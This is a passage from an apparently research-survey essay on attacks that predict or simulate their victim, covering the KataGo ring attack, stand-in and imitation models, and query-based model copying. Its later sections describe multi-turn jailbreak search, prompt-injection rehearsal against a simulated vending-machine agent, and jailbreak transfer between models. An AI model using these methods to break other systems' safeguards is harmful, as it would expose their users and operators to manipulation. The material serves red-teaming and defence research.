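| 600 | 81–91% |

Without search, the attacker plays straight from its small network and doesn't predict KataGo's replies. The lowest win rate without search was 13%, from an attacker that won 81% with its full search. The attackers are weak players, so winning even 13% of games against a superhuman program shows that part of the attack is stored in the trained weights. Most of the wins still depended on search. One attacker did as well with 64 visits as with 600.

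The test does not show how much of the gain from search comes from predicting the victim. Search lets the attacker look ahead and also uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, so removing search removes both. Testing an attacker that searches with 600 visits but uses its own network for both players would separate the two effects. If it did nearly as well as A-MCTS-S, most of the benefit would come from looking ahead.

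Training also raised the attacker's win rate a great deal while the victim model stayed the same. After 220 million training steps, the ring attacker consistently beat KataGo without search but won almost no games against it at 4,096 visits. Its win rate at 4,096 visits against KataGo with the passing rule later rose to 64.6%, then 94%, and finally 95.7%. The attacker used A-MCTS-S throughout training, so the improvement must have come from what its own network had learned.

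The final attacker learned, among other things, to set deeper traps. Wang and colleagues compared 25 games that the older ring attacker had won against KataGo with 1,600 visits and 25 that the final attacker had won against KataGo with ten million. They counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture of the ring. The average was 6.36 moves for the older attacker and 8.36 for the final one, a statistically significant difference. Selection may explain some of the difference, because KataGo with ten million visits escapes the shallow traps and only the deep ones remain among its losses. But the final attacker won most of its games at that level, so selection probably cannot explain all of it.

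Training against a searching victim can therefore replace some of the simulation during play. The attacker learns which traps still work when the victim searches, and can then choose them without running the victim's search in its own tree. This would explain why A-MCTS-R helped the passing attacker so much at eight visits, since that attacker had never met a searching victim in training. It would also explain why the final ring attacker, which had trained against victims using up to 131,072 visits, gained nothing in the settings tested.

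The attackers trained with A-MCTS-S, and their policy heads learned to imitate the results of searches that predicted KataGo's replies. An attacker that plays without search still benefits from those predictions, so comparisons during play may understate how much the simulation contributed to the attack as a whole.

Some exploits need no model of the victim even in training. Wang and colleagues wrote a script that plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as it can. Playing white against a version of KataGo that used neither search nor the passing rule, the script won 45% of its games, mostly because white gets bonus points for moving second. It stopped working well once KataGo used four visits, and it failed when KataGo used the passing rule. The ring attack is harder to discover, and the team did not know of the weakness until their attacker found it. A Go expert could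 then study the attacker's games and carry out the attack by hand.

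## Building a stand-in for a victim whose internals are hidden

An attacker that cannot run its victim's network has to predict the victim's replies with another model, called a stand-in. It can use a similar system, train a model to imitate the victim's observed play, or query the victim and train a copy on its answers.

### Borrowing a similar program

Wang and colleagues tested their ring attacker against two other Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without adapting it. The attacker's network had trained only against KataGo, and its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's moves. Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. At these settings, both programs usually beat KataGo when KataGo uses 128 visits, a level the team estimates is already superhuman.

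The attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With samples of this size, the true win rates could plausibly be about 3% to 12% and 1% to 8%, respectively. A player of the attacker's general strength should win almost no games against either program, so KataGo is evidently not the only program with the weakness. But the attacker won 82% of its games against KataGo with a million visits, so most of its success did not carry over.

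The attacker's network was now facing an unfamiliar opponent, and its search was also predicting that opponent's moves with the wrong model. Testing the same attacker with Leela Zero's network at the victim's turns in the search would separate the two effects. If the win rate rose sharply, the wrong predictions were the main problem.

People have transferred the attack much more successfully than the program did. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on the KGS server against JBXKata005, which was unaffiliated with the team and was the strongest bot available there at the time. According to *Human games*, Pelrine captured the ring in the lost game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a top human player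 beat practically anyone. JBXKata005 is a customised KataGo, so these games show transfer within one family of programs. Pelrine also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and beat it at 100,000.

Pelrine followed the program's general plan while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. By move 36 of a game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had placed the small group that lures KataGo into building a ring. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

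A person can adjust this plan whenever the victim does something unexpected, while the program's search keeps predicting KataGo's replies. But Pelrine is also a far better Go player than the attacking program, and most of the games against Leela Zero used about a tenth of the visits. So the gap between 6 wins in 9 games and 8 wins in 132 does not measure the value of predicting the opponent correctly.

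Other players have since used the ring attack successfully by hand against ELF OpenGo, Sai, and FineArt, a closed Chinese program. Wang and colleagues list these successes without win rates. FineArt matters most here because its network is private, and the attack that worked on it came from experiments on a program that anyone can download.

Attacks can still fail to transfer between much more closely related networks. Wang and colleagues trained one attacker against KataGo's final network and another against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, then tested each against both networks. Each attacker did better against the network it had trained on, however much the victim searched. The ring attacker's final method did transfer to the earlier checkpoint.

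These results are consistent with each other if a weakness transfers between programs more easily than the particular moves that exploit it. Several programs may misjudge rings in the same way but differ in how readily they build one and in which threats they answer. An attacker that has learned one program's habits would then play poorly against another, while a person who knows only the general plan could still carry it out.

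### Imitating the victim from its play

If no similar system is close enough, the attacker can train a model on the victim's own moves. Wang and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a variant called A-MCTS-VM that would do this with a copy of the victim's network. Because the copy would start with everything the network has learned about Go, it would only have to learn how search changes the victim's moves in the kind of position that the attack produces.

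An attacker without white-box access cannot copy the victim's weights. It could instead train a model from random weights to play like KataGo, but Wang and colleagues expect this to take even more data than the tens of millions of time steps that models that imitate simulated robots have needed.

If KataGo makes about 100 moves per game, the ring attacker's million training games contain about 100 million examples of KataGo's choices to train a stand-in on. But an attacker that can run the victim a million times on its own computers hardly needs a stand-in. Playing that many games against a program on someone else's server could be slow and expensive, and the owner would probably notice.

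The robot experiments come from Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, who trained an attacker and an imitator of its victim at the same time. The imitator learns through a contest between two networks. One network, the discriminator, gives a score $D(s,b)$ for how much action $b$ in state $s$ looks like the victim's. The imitator chooses actions and receives a higher reward when the discriminator mistakes them for the victim's. At each step, the imitator predicts the victim's next action $\hat b$, and the attacker chooses its own action with this prediction as an extra input:

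$$a \sim \pi_\alpha(a \mid s, \hat b)$$

There is no search tree. The attacker learns by trial and error what to do when it expects a given action.

In a second version, the imitator's reward is $\log D(s,b) - r_\alpha(s)$, where $r_\alpha$ is the attacker's reward. Subtracting $r_\alpha$ pushes the imitator towards actions that are bad for the attacker, so it represents a somewhat stronger opponent than the real victim. Bui and colleagues added this term as a hedge because the imitator has seen little of the victim's play early in training. Giving some weight to a strong opponent in classical opponent-model search serves a similar purpose.

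Each attacker trained for 35 million time steps on one graphics processor, then played 1,000 games against a fixed victim. The table compares its win rates with those of two methods that have no imitator, one by Gleave and colleagues and a later one by Guo and colleagues:

| Game | Gleave's method | Guo's method | With imitator | With stronger imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty kicks | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
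| Runner and blocker | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo, humanoid robots | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo, four-legged robots | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Guo's method is the fairest comparison, because the attackers with imitators use a similar training objective. The imitator doubled the win rate in humanoid sumo, helped a little with penalty kicks, and did not help in the contest between a runner and a blocker. Four-legged sumo often ends in a draw, and the attackers there learned to avoid losing. Differences of a few points may be unreliable, since Bui and colleagues got 56% from Gleave's method in a game where Gleave and colleagues had reported 86%.

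In another test, Bui and colleagues removed the victim from the attacker's observations but kept the imitator's predictions. In humanoid sumo, the win rate of Guo's attacker fell from 36% to 1%, while the attacker with an imitator fell only from 73% to 69%, so it was clearly using the predictions. The imitator presumably still saw the victim, though, so its predictions also contained some information about the victim's position.

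The imitator is an aid here and not a requirement, since Gleave and colleagues had beaten black-box victims without one.

### Rebuilding the victim as a program

Some victims can be copied from far less data. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to reconstruct hidden game-playing programs by watching them play. The 75 programs covered five games, including poker and a robot battle. In each of five rounds, the language model saw the hidden program play against 20 sampled opponents and could also write up to five opponents of its own to provoke informative behaviour. It then wrote a program meant to make the same moves.

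Rahmani and colleagues scored the copies by how far their actions were from the hidden program's on new games. In poker, for example, betting 90 chips instead of 100 is a small error and folding is a large one. If $D_0$ is the average distance for a simple starting program and $D_{\min}$ the smallest that the language model reached in any round, the score is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}$$

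The best model, GPT-5, closed 72% of the distance on average, and the worst closed 34%. No model made perfect or nearly perfect copies of more than 7 of the 75 programs. One open-weight model closed 51% for about six cents per hidden program, while the most expensive runs cost $7 to $13. Stronger programs were no harder to copy than weaker ones.

Choosing the opponents improved the copies in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game that Rahmani and colleagues compared, but the gain was concentrated in the stronger models. It was small for GPT-5, whose average distance fell from 0.16 to 0.15.

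The language models then used the copies to write opponents that would beat the hidden programs. The copies measurably helped, especially for the weaker models, which otherwise struggled to find a good counter-strategy. This is close to what an attacker wants, since the resulting opponents win through legal moves. But the hidden programs were short, from 29 to 443 lines of code, and language models had written them. A few hundred games may be enough to infer a rule such as "go to the nearest food", but they give little evidence of what a network like KataGo's will do in a position unlike any in those games.

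### Imitators for attacks on observations

Several other attacks use stand-ins to work out how to change what the victim sees. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the basic method. The attacker trains a stand-in to imitate the victim, uses the stand-in's internals to calculate a small input change that alters the stand-in's action, and applies the same change to the victim's input.

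In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked teams of AI players by first training an imitator of each team member from its observations and actions. At every step, the attack picks one team member and a harmful action, then uses the imitator to find an altered observation that should trigger the action. In four simulated battles and football scenarios with fewer than ten agents, the attack cut the team's win rate from 100% to 0%. In two larger battles, it cut the win rate from 100% to 22% and from 94% to 28%.

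*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) applies the method to a traffic-light controller. The attacker sees and falsifies only the reported queues on its own approach to the junction. It has no access to the controller's weights or rewards, so it fits the stand-in to logs of those queues and the controller's decisions. The false reports it finds using the stand-in also work on the real controller.

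Unlike a Go player, these attackers can alter the victim's inputs directly. Their stand-ins also have an easier job, because they have to indicate which small change will push the victim towards another action now, while a stand-in in a search tree has to predict replies many moves ahead. The attackers still need some record of the victim's behaviour. As *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, learning a stand-in policy requires at least pairs of observations and actions.

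### Copying the victim through queries

An attacker that can choose the victim's inputs learns faster than one that has to wait for interesting positions to arise. It learns faster still if the victim returns probabilities instead of a single choice. If a victim errs 80% of the time in some position, one query for its probabilities gives that rate exactly. An estimate from ten observed replies has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and even in a long game the same position may never come up ten times.

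For very simple models, queries can recover the victim completely. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability $p$, satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Each query supplies the inputs $x$ and the probability $p$, which together give a linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with 10 inputs has 11 unknowns, so 11 suitable queries are enough to find them all. Tramèr and colleagues described this kind of attack in 2016. Large networks can't be solved this simply, so attackers usually settle for a copy that behaves similarly. Papernot and colleagues used such copies in 2017 to find inputs that also fooled the original classifier.

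*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes attacks on models that make predictions from rows of a table. For each victim, the attacker trains a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units to match the victim's output probabilities. The attacker then uses this copy's gradients to find small changes to a row that alter the copy's prediction, and tries the changed row on the victim. This method recovers the victim's behaviour on a particular dataset, but not its weights.

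A copy of the victim mainly reduces the number of queries a search-based attacker needs to make to the real one. An attacker with free, unlimited queries could use the victim itself in its search tree, as the KataGo attacker did. At 600 visits per move, that takes up to 600 queries for each of the attacker's moves, or up to 60,000 in a game where it makes 100 moves. A million training games could take up to 60 billion. That many queries would be impractical through a paid or rate-limited interface, but the attacker could use far fewer to build a copy and then run the search against it on its own hardware.

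### The benefit of seeing inside

Even a good copy of the victim's behaviour lacks some information that white-box access provides. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in a simulated football game. They trained attackers against 20 fixed victims for 50 million time steps each. The black-box attackers saw only the game. Others also saw the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of how the game was going, or the activations in the last layer of its network, or all of these.

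Every kind of extra information improved the attackers' results, and the activations helped most. Attackers that saw activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box attackers after 50 million, and they ended up stronger. All the attackers used ordinary reinforcement learning without a search tree, so the result does not show how much activations would help a planner that already predicts its victim's replies. Both sides also act at the same time in this game, so some of the benefit may come from knowing what the victim is about to do.

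An imitator can predict the victim's next action, as in the experiments of Bui and colleagues, but nothing in its training makes its activations match the victim's. The victim's activations, which helped most in the football game, are therefore the hardest information to reconstruct from outside. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage for developers, who can use white-box attacks to find flaws in their own systems before others do.

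### Accuracy at the victim's mistakes

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a stand-in is for an attack. Suppose the victim falls into a trap in 10 out of every 1,000 positions. A stand-in that wrongly predicts the victim will avoid all ten traps, but predicts its move correctly everywhere else, is 99% accurate, and a search that relies on it will find none of the traps. A stand-in that predicts the victim's mistake in all ten traps, but its move in only 590 of the other positions, is 60% accurate and reveals all ten.

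Some of the second stand-in's 400 wrong predictions may be blunders that the real victim would not make, and the attacker will steer towards them. Simulating the victim with too few visits carries the same danger. An attacker therefore needs a model that reproduces the victim's mistakes without adding others that would affect the attack.

A few wrong predictions can greatly weaken an attack, as they did in the passing attack on KataGo. KataGo's policy head probably predicts most of the moves that KataGo chooses with eight visits, but it was too often wrong about the early pass on which the attack depended. Because of these errors, the attacker lost most of its games when it could have won most of them.

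Common measures of a copy's quality do not test these positions separately. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* measures how often the copy and the victim agree on unaltered inputs, and Rahmani and colleagues average their measure over games against ordinary opponents. Both also try the resulting attack or counter-strategy on the real victim, which is a more informative test.

A mathematical result by Bui and colleagues shows how demanding a guarantee would be. Let $V(\pi)$ be the most that an attacker can earn against policy $\pi$, with rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ at each step. For a victim $\pi_v$ and a stand-in $\hat\pi_v$,

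$$|V(\hat\pi_v) - V(\pi_v)| \le \frac{\gamma R\sqrt{2\ln 2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward in one step, counted as the attacker's reward minus the victim's. The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are in the state where they differ most. An average over states would not be enough, because the attacker can seek out the worst one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound rules nothing out unless the policies are within about one percentage point of each other in every state. Real stand-ins can work with much larger errors, but no guarantee of this kind covers them.

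The practical remedy is to train the stand-in on data from the situations the attack produces. Bui and colleagues trained their imitator on the victim's replies to the attacker, and A-MCTS-VM would do the same in Go. *SEBA* (2025) describes a related method for attacks on a victim's visual input. It runs the victim on the altered images and trains a stand-in to estimate the resulting rewards. In each case, a trap that fails against the real victim becomes a training example that corrects the stand-in. The stand-in also needs further training as the attacker changes, because new plans lead to positions where it has few examples of the victim's play.

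This correction works only for mistakes that the attacker has already provoked or come close to provoking. Before the ring attack, an imitator trained on KataGo's ordinary games would have learned very little about how KataGo handles rings. A stand-in with a similar design and training might have had the same weakness, as Leela Zero did.

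## Simulating language models and agents as victims

A conversation with a language model has much the same structure as a game against a fixed program. The attacker and the model exchange messages until the attacker succeeds or gives up. The goal is often a jailbreak, in which the model gives help that its developer trained it to refuse. *There are Levels to It* (2025) treats such a conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard form of a one-player planning problem. An attacker can then value a message for what it may lead to several turns later, even if the next reply is a refusal. The calculation is the same as in the attack on KataGo, with messages in place of moves.

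### Rewindable access

The KataGo attacker needed a copy of KataGo's network to simulate the victim's moves in its search tree. An attacker targeting a language model can often send a message, read the reply, then return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different message. Access is rewindable when the attacker can do this at will and the abandoned attempts do not affect the victim's later replies. With rewindable access, the attacker can plan using the victim's actual replies and needs no separate model of it.

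This is close to what is called grey-box access in Go, because the attacker can run the victim on any conversation it can write, but it may get less information back. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers that receive the model's output probabilities from those that see only the generated text. An attacker that sees only text gets one sampled reply per query.

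On the other hand, each reply already reflects any reasoning the victim does before answering. The KataGo attacker had to either simulate the victim's search, which took a lot of compute, or leave that search out. An attacker can get the equivalent of the full simulation from a reasoning model with one query.

An attacker cannot always return a victim to an earlier state. An agent cannot unsend an email, and a model with memory of earlier conversations does not go back to its old state. Providers can also limit requests or block users who set off safety filters too often. For this reason, *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) limits the number of queries in its tests.

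Rewinding also lets the attacker keep a lucky reply. If a model complies with a harmful request one time in ten, an attacker that asks ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sampled ten replies to every prompt and computed the average and highest harmfulness scores. The highest score matters most to an attacker that can retry, but an attacker with only one live attempt needs a high average.

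### Long replies, uncertain scores and no fixed rules

A Go player chooses among at most 361 points and a pass, but a message or a reply can be any text. A search over conversations cannot list every option, so a language model writes a few candidate messages and the search typically samples one reply to each. Even then, a tree with four candidates at each of five turns would contain 1,364 exchanges. Replies also rarely recur word for word, so the samples give little evidence of how likely each one is.

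The rules of Go decide who has won, but in a conversation another model usually scores the replies. A search that maximises the score will also find replies that this model overrates. Donkers's game programs had the same problem when they steered towards positions they overrated. Nasr and colleagues warn that automatic raters can also be attacked, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

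A common precaution is to use different scorers for the search and the final verdict. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one model steers a tree search and a separate panel of judge models gives the verdict. Guo and colleagues trained their attacker with one classifier and tested it with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o's ratings agreed fairly well with those of three human experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agents that take actions are easier to score. In most scenarios of the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action.

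A conversation also has no rules that define legal moves, so experimenters have to decide which attacks are fair. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) automatically rejects attacks that alter parts of the scenario a real attacker could not reach. Guo and colleagues discard branches in which the attacker's output is malformed or the conversation drifts off topic. Without this pruning, the attack success rate fell by an average of 25 percentage points across three targets.

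### Planning over several turns

Two methods for red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) apply Monte Carlo tree search almost directly to conversations. In *MUSE* (2025), the search follows a selection rule down the tree, an attacking model writes a message, and the real defender replies. The conversation continues until the attack succeeds or reaches the turn limit, and the search then passes the result back up the tree. *LLaVAShield* (2025) applies a similar search to models that take images as well as text. It uses the same kind of selection rule as KataGo and plays the conversation forward for a limited number of turns. An evaluator then scores the last reply from 1 to 5, and the rescaled score becomes the branch's value.

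Both methods use the victim itself as the simulator inside a planner, but they treat chance differently from A-MCTS-S. A-MCTS-S draws a new reply on each visit, so rare mistakes get little weight. In the conversation trees, each branch stores a message with the one reply it received, and the search can return to a lucky branch any number of times. This does no harm if the attacker can continue that same conversation, but if the attacker has to start again with a live victim, the plan may depend on a reply that the victim probably won't give.

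Guo and colleagues used a search tree only during training. They trained an attacker with 8 billion parameters against a frozen victim with 1 billion parameters. At each point in a conversation of up to five turns, the attacker tried four messages, and reinforcement learning favoured the conversations that succeeded. In the tests, the attacker used no tree and reacted to each reply. It faced twelve models that it had not trained against and saw only their text, so the small victim had served as a stand-in for all of them.

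These are the average success rates on 200 harmful requests, compared with four of the eight earlier methods they tested:

| Method | Six closed models | Six open models |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense suffix found by optimisation | 7.4% | 17.3% |
| Single prompt, refined after each reply | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| Single prompt, refined with a search tree | 18.2% | 26.6% |
| Conversation planned by several cooperating models | 29.3% | 45.2% |
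| Guo's trained attacker | 82.7% | 80.2% |

The methods also differ in their training and models, so the large gap in the last row does not isolate the benefit of tree search. A separate test with a smaller training set comes closer to doing so. Replacing the tree with independent practice conversations against the same victim lowered the success rate by 9.8 points on average. Success rose with conversation length up to five turns and declined slightly at seven. But the targets gave a fully harmful reply on the first turn in 26% of conversations, so a fair share of the successes needed only one turn.

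Most of this attack's effectiveness evidently comes from the trained policy, whereas the later Go attackers of Tseng and colleagues won mostly because of search.

### Rehearsing an attack on an agent

Agents face a different kind of attack called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that simulates its victim, a browser agent. During its reasoning, the attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the injection and repeats the process several times before committing to a final version.

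This attacker has access to the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders lack because OpenAI does not show it to users. It found attacks that steered the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, but OpenAI does not report the attacker's success rates.

Wallace and colleagues, also at OpenAI, report measurements for a later system called GPT-Red. The attacker can call the defender as a tool and receives the defender's actions, feedback from judge models and often the probabilities of the defender's words. The number of calls is limited, but access is fully rewindable because the trial runs don't affect the final attempt.

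To test whether this feedback helps, Wallace and colleagues had an untrained attacker either make independent attempts or revise its attack after each response, with the same number of calls to the defender in both cases. Revising succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of calls, so the attacker benefits from seeing the victim's responses as well as from having more chances.

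On scenarios from the competition of Dziemian and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human attackers when it had to submit a single attack without testing it, and clearly better when it could call the defender as a tool. Training GPT-5.5 with this tool produced GPT-Red, which did better still. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for humans.

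In most of these tests, the attacker makes one move, planting a text, and the simulation plays out what the victim does next. The attacker's planning includes the victim, but it doesn't search a tree of alternating moves as in Go. GPT-Red's training also includes some attacks that take several turns.

Practising on a simulation matters most when the attacker cannot reset the real victim and try again. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices, ordering stock and talking to customers. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a close simulation of it. After practising on the simulation, it attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.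 The test covered one system and used a close simulation, so it is only weak evidence of how often a rehearsed attack would work with a less accurate simulation.

Attackers of this kind can specialize in particular victims, as adversarial policies did in Go. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker did well mainly against that defender and worse against others. In another experiment, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine fixed defenders at once. The attacks it found for one defender did not always work on the other eight, which suggests it had learned to probe each defender for its particular weaknesses.

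### Trying many inputs

Much of the best-known work on attacking language models does not plan ahead. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against twelve published defences. Each attack is a loop that proposes inputs, scores what the defended system does with them, and uses the scores to propose better ones. The loop tests inputs on the real system and does not consider later turns of a conversation.

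Even so, most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. For example, the defence MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive search raised the success rate to 96%. The attacker's access varied with the defence, and against detectors that flag suspicious inputs it also included the detector's confidence score.

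In one test, knowing the victim's design made an attack more successful. The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. An attacker who didn't know about this second run succeeded 76% of the time, while one with full knowledge of the defence succeeded 95% of the time. Both could test their inputs on the real system, so the extra knowledge helped the attacker think of better inputs rather than predict the replies to them.

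On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human attackers together succeeded in all of them. The human attacks came from a competition with more than 500 participants, so this result doesn't compare the search with a typical person. GPT-Red outperformed humans nine months later, but on different scenarios and against a different victim.

Dziemian and colleagues collected about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see how a model responded and try again, but each attack consisted of a single planted text. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. At a rate of 0.5%, someone making independent attempts would need 200 on average to succeed once, which is not many for an automated attacker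 with rewindable access. Real attackers would usually know less than these participants, who saw the whole conversation where their text would appear.

### Transfer between language models

An attacker without rewindable access can prepare its attack on another model. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that nonsense suffixes optimised on open models could also jailbreak closed ones. Newer models resist this method much better. When Guo and colleagues tested it against six closed models, it succeeded 7.4% of the time on average, and never against Claude 4 Sonnet or o3-mini. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) suggests that transfer fails because the suffix draws the original model's attention away from the harmful part of the request, but loses much of this effect on another model.

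Other attacks transfer better. *JailBound* (2026) optimises attacks on one open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and applies them to other models without any adjustment:

| Target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 41.2% |
| Gemma 3, 9 billion parameters | 43.9% |

The three closed models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for the latest closed models. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on models it had not trained against, and the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models.

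Guo and colleagues' attacker transferred far better than any of these fixed texts, with a 71% success rate against Claude 4 Sonnet after training on a tiny open model. The studies use different requests and judges, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But a likely reason is that a trained policy, unlike a fixed text, can respond to the new victim's replies. In Go, too, a person who understood the ring attack could adapt it to Leela Zero far better than the program that had discovered it.

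### Simulating the other side of a negotiation

Language-model agents can also exploit each other through ordinary bargaining. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a negotiating agent that simulates its opponent before sending each message. In one game, a seller with a production cost of 43 bargains with a buyer who can pay up to 63, and neither knows the other's limit. The same two agents play repeatedly, so each has a record of earlier rounds, but neither can return the other to an earlier state.

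The agent gives this record to another language model, which plays the opponent. At each turn, the agent drafts five messages based on different strategies, plays each one forward to the end of the negotiation against this stand-in, and sends the one with the best result. When it is unclear how the opponent would reply, the stand-in is instructed to assume the reply that suits the agent. Bui and colleagues did the opposite, pushing their imitator towards replies that hurt the attacker. Optimism makes more sense in a repeated game, where the agent loses one round if an offer fails and learns something about its opponent.

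The opponent in these tests was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also adapted from round to round. The table gives the gain in reward over the same agent without any of these methods, first as buyer and then as seller:

| How the agent chooses its message | Claude | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model judges the drafts without simulation | +0.7 / +2.1 | +4.1 / +18.1 | −1.8 / +10.6 |
| The agent imagines the rest of the negotiation itself | 0.0 / +1.4 | +2.6 / +11.1 | +0.3 / +5.3 |
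| Separate opponent model, drafts without set strategies | −1.2 / +2.8 | +1.6 / +11.6 | −1.8 / −1.3 |
| Separate opponent model, drafts from five strategies | +3.0 / +2.8 | +10.0 / +18.5 | +4.8 / +14.7 |

The full method did best in every column, though some of its leads are well within the margins of error, which are mostly around 2. The closest test of what a separate opponent model adds is the comparison with the agent that imagines the rest of the negotiation, because both look ahead to the end. The full method leads that agent by 1.4 to 9.5, but the separate model also uses more computation. Simulation was much less useful when the drafts did not come from distinct strategies, and in four of those six cases it did worse than a judge that simulated nothing.

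With Gemini as the agent, choosing among four drafts took about 11 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as running the plain agent. Choosing among ten took about 29 times as many as the plain agent and brought hardly any further gain.

Better prediction doesn't have to hurt the other side. In a second game, where the two agents trade resources they value differently, their combined gain was highest when both used the method. In Sang and Chen's small game tree, by contrast, both players did worse when each modelled the other.

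Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from a poor opponent model. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that, at the opponent's turn $h$, the model's probability for any set of replies is off by at most $\epsilon_h$. Then the model misjudges the value of any plan by at most

$$\sum_h \epsilon_h$$

With five replies and an error of 0.02 at each, the errors add up to 0.1. An agent that picks the best-looking plan can lose up to twice that, because it may overrate one plan and underrate another. Liu and colleagues leave out this factor of two, but a simple case shows it is needed. If the model gives two replies even odds and the true odds are 60 to 40, the agent may choose a plan that works 40% of the time over one that works 60%, and so lose 0.2 from an error of 0.1.

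### Testing the victim model on its own

In Go, Wang and colleagues could switch from A-MCTS-S to A-MCTS-R and change only how the search predicted the victim's replies. None of these studies of language models makes the same comparison inside a planner. Liu and colleagues came close by checking their opponent model against the real opponent, and found that it identified the best draft more often as the record grew. But they did not measure how much more the agent would have earned by planning with the real opponent, the counterpart of A-MCTS-R.

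Angell and colleagues did isolate the effect of a stand-in's quality, though for single-prompt attacks. They first compared 20 open models and found that strong jailbreaks transferred more reliably between models that represent harmless prompts in similar ways. Then, in three pairs of models, they trained the stand-in to imitate the target's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. Attacks optimised on the retrained stand-in worked better on the target than those optimised on the original.

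The stand-in was not trained on any of the target's responses to jailbreaks, but imitating the target's ordinary behaviour apparently made its internal representations more like the target's, and it acquired some of the same weaknesses. This is more encouraging for attackers than the case of KataGo, where ordinary games would have contained very little about the ring attack. It doesn't show whether such a stand-in would also predict replies well enough to plan a whole conversation. To test that, researchers could give an attacker like GPT-Red a tool that runs the stand-in instead of the real defender, allow the same number of calls, and compare the success rates.

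## Secrecy, unpredictability and retraining as defences

An attacker that plans by simulating its victim needs something to simulate, so keeping the victim's network private looks like a natural defence. The argument for secrecy runs as follows:

1. To plan against a victim, an attacker has to predict its replies.
2. To predict its replies, the attacker needs the victim itself or a close stand-in.
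3. Secrecy denies the attacker both.
4. Secrecy therefore protects the victim.

Each premise holds for only some attacks. The argument also covers only attackers that plan, so it doesn't apply to someone who already knows a winning trick.

### How much prediction an attack needs

The passing attack supports the first premise, because when KataGo used eight visits per move, the attack won most of its games only if it predicted KataGo's replies accurately. The ring attack needed much less accuracy. It usually won even when KataGo searched heavily, although it predicted replies as if KataGo did not search at all.

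People have beaten KataGo without simulating it. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary of the research, describes the ring attack as simple enough to teach to a person, who can then win unaided. Kellin Pelrine won this way repeatedly.

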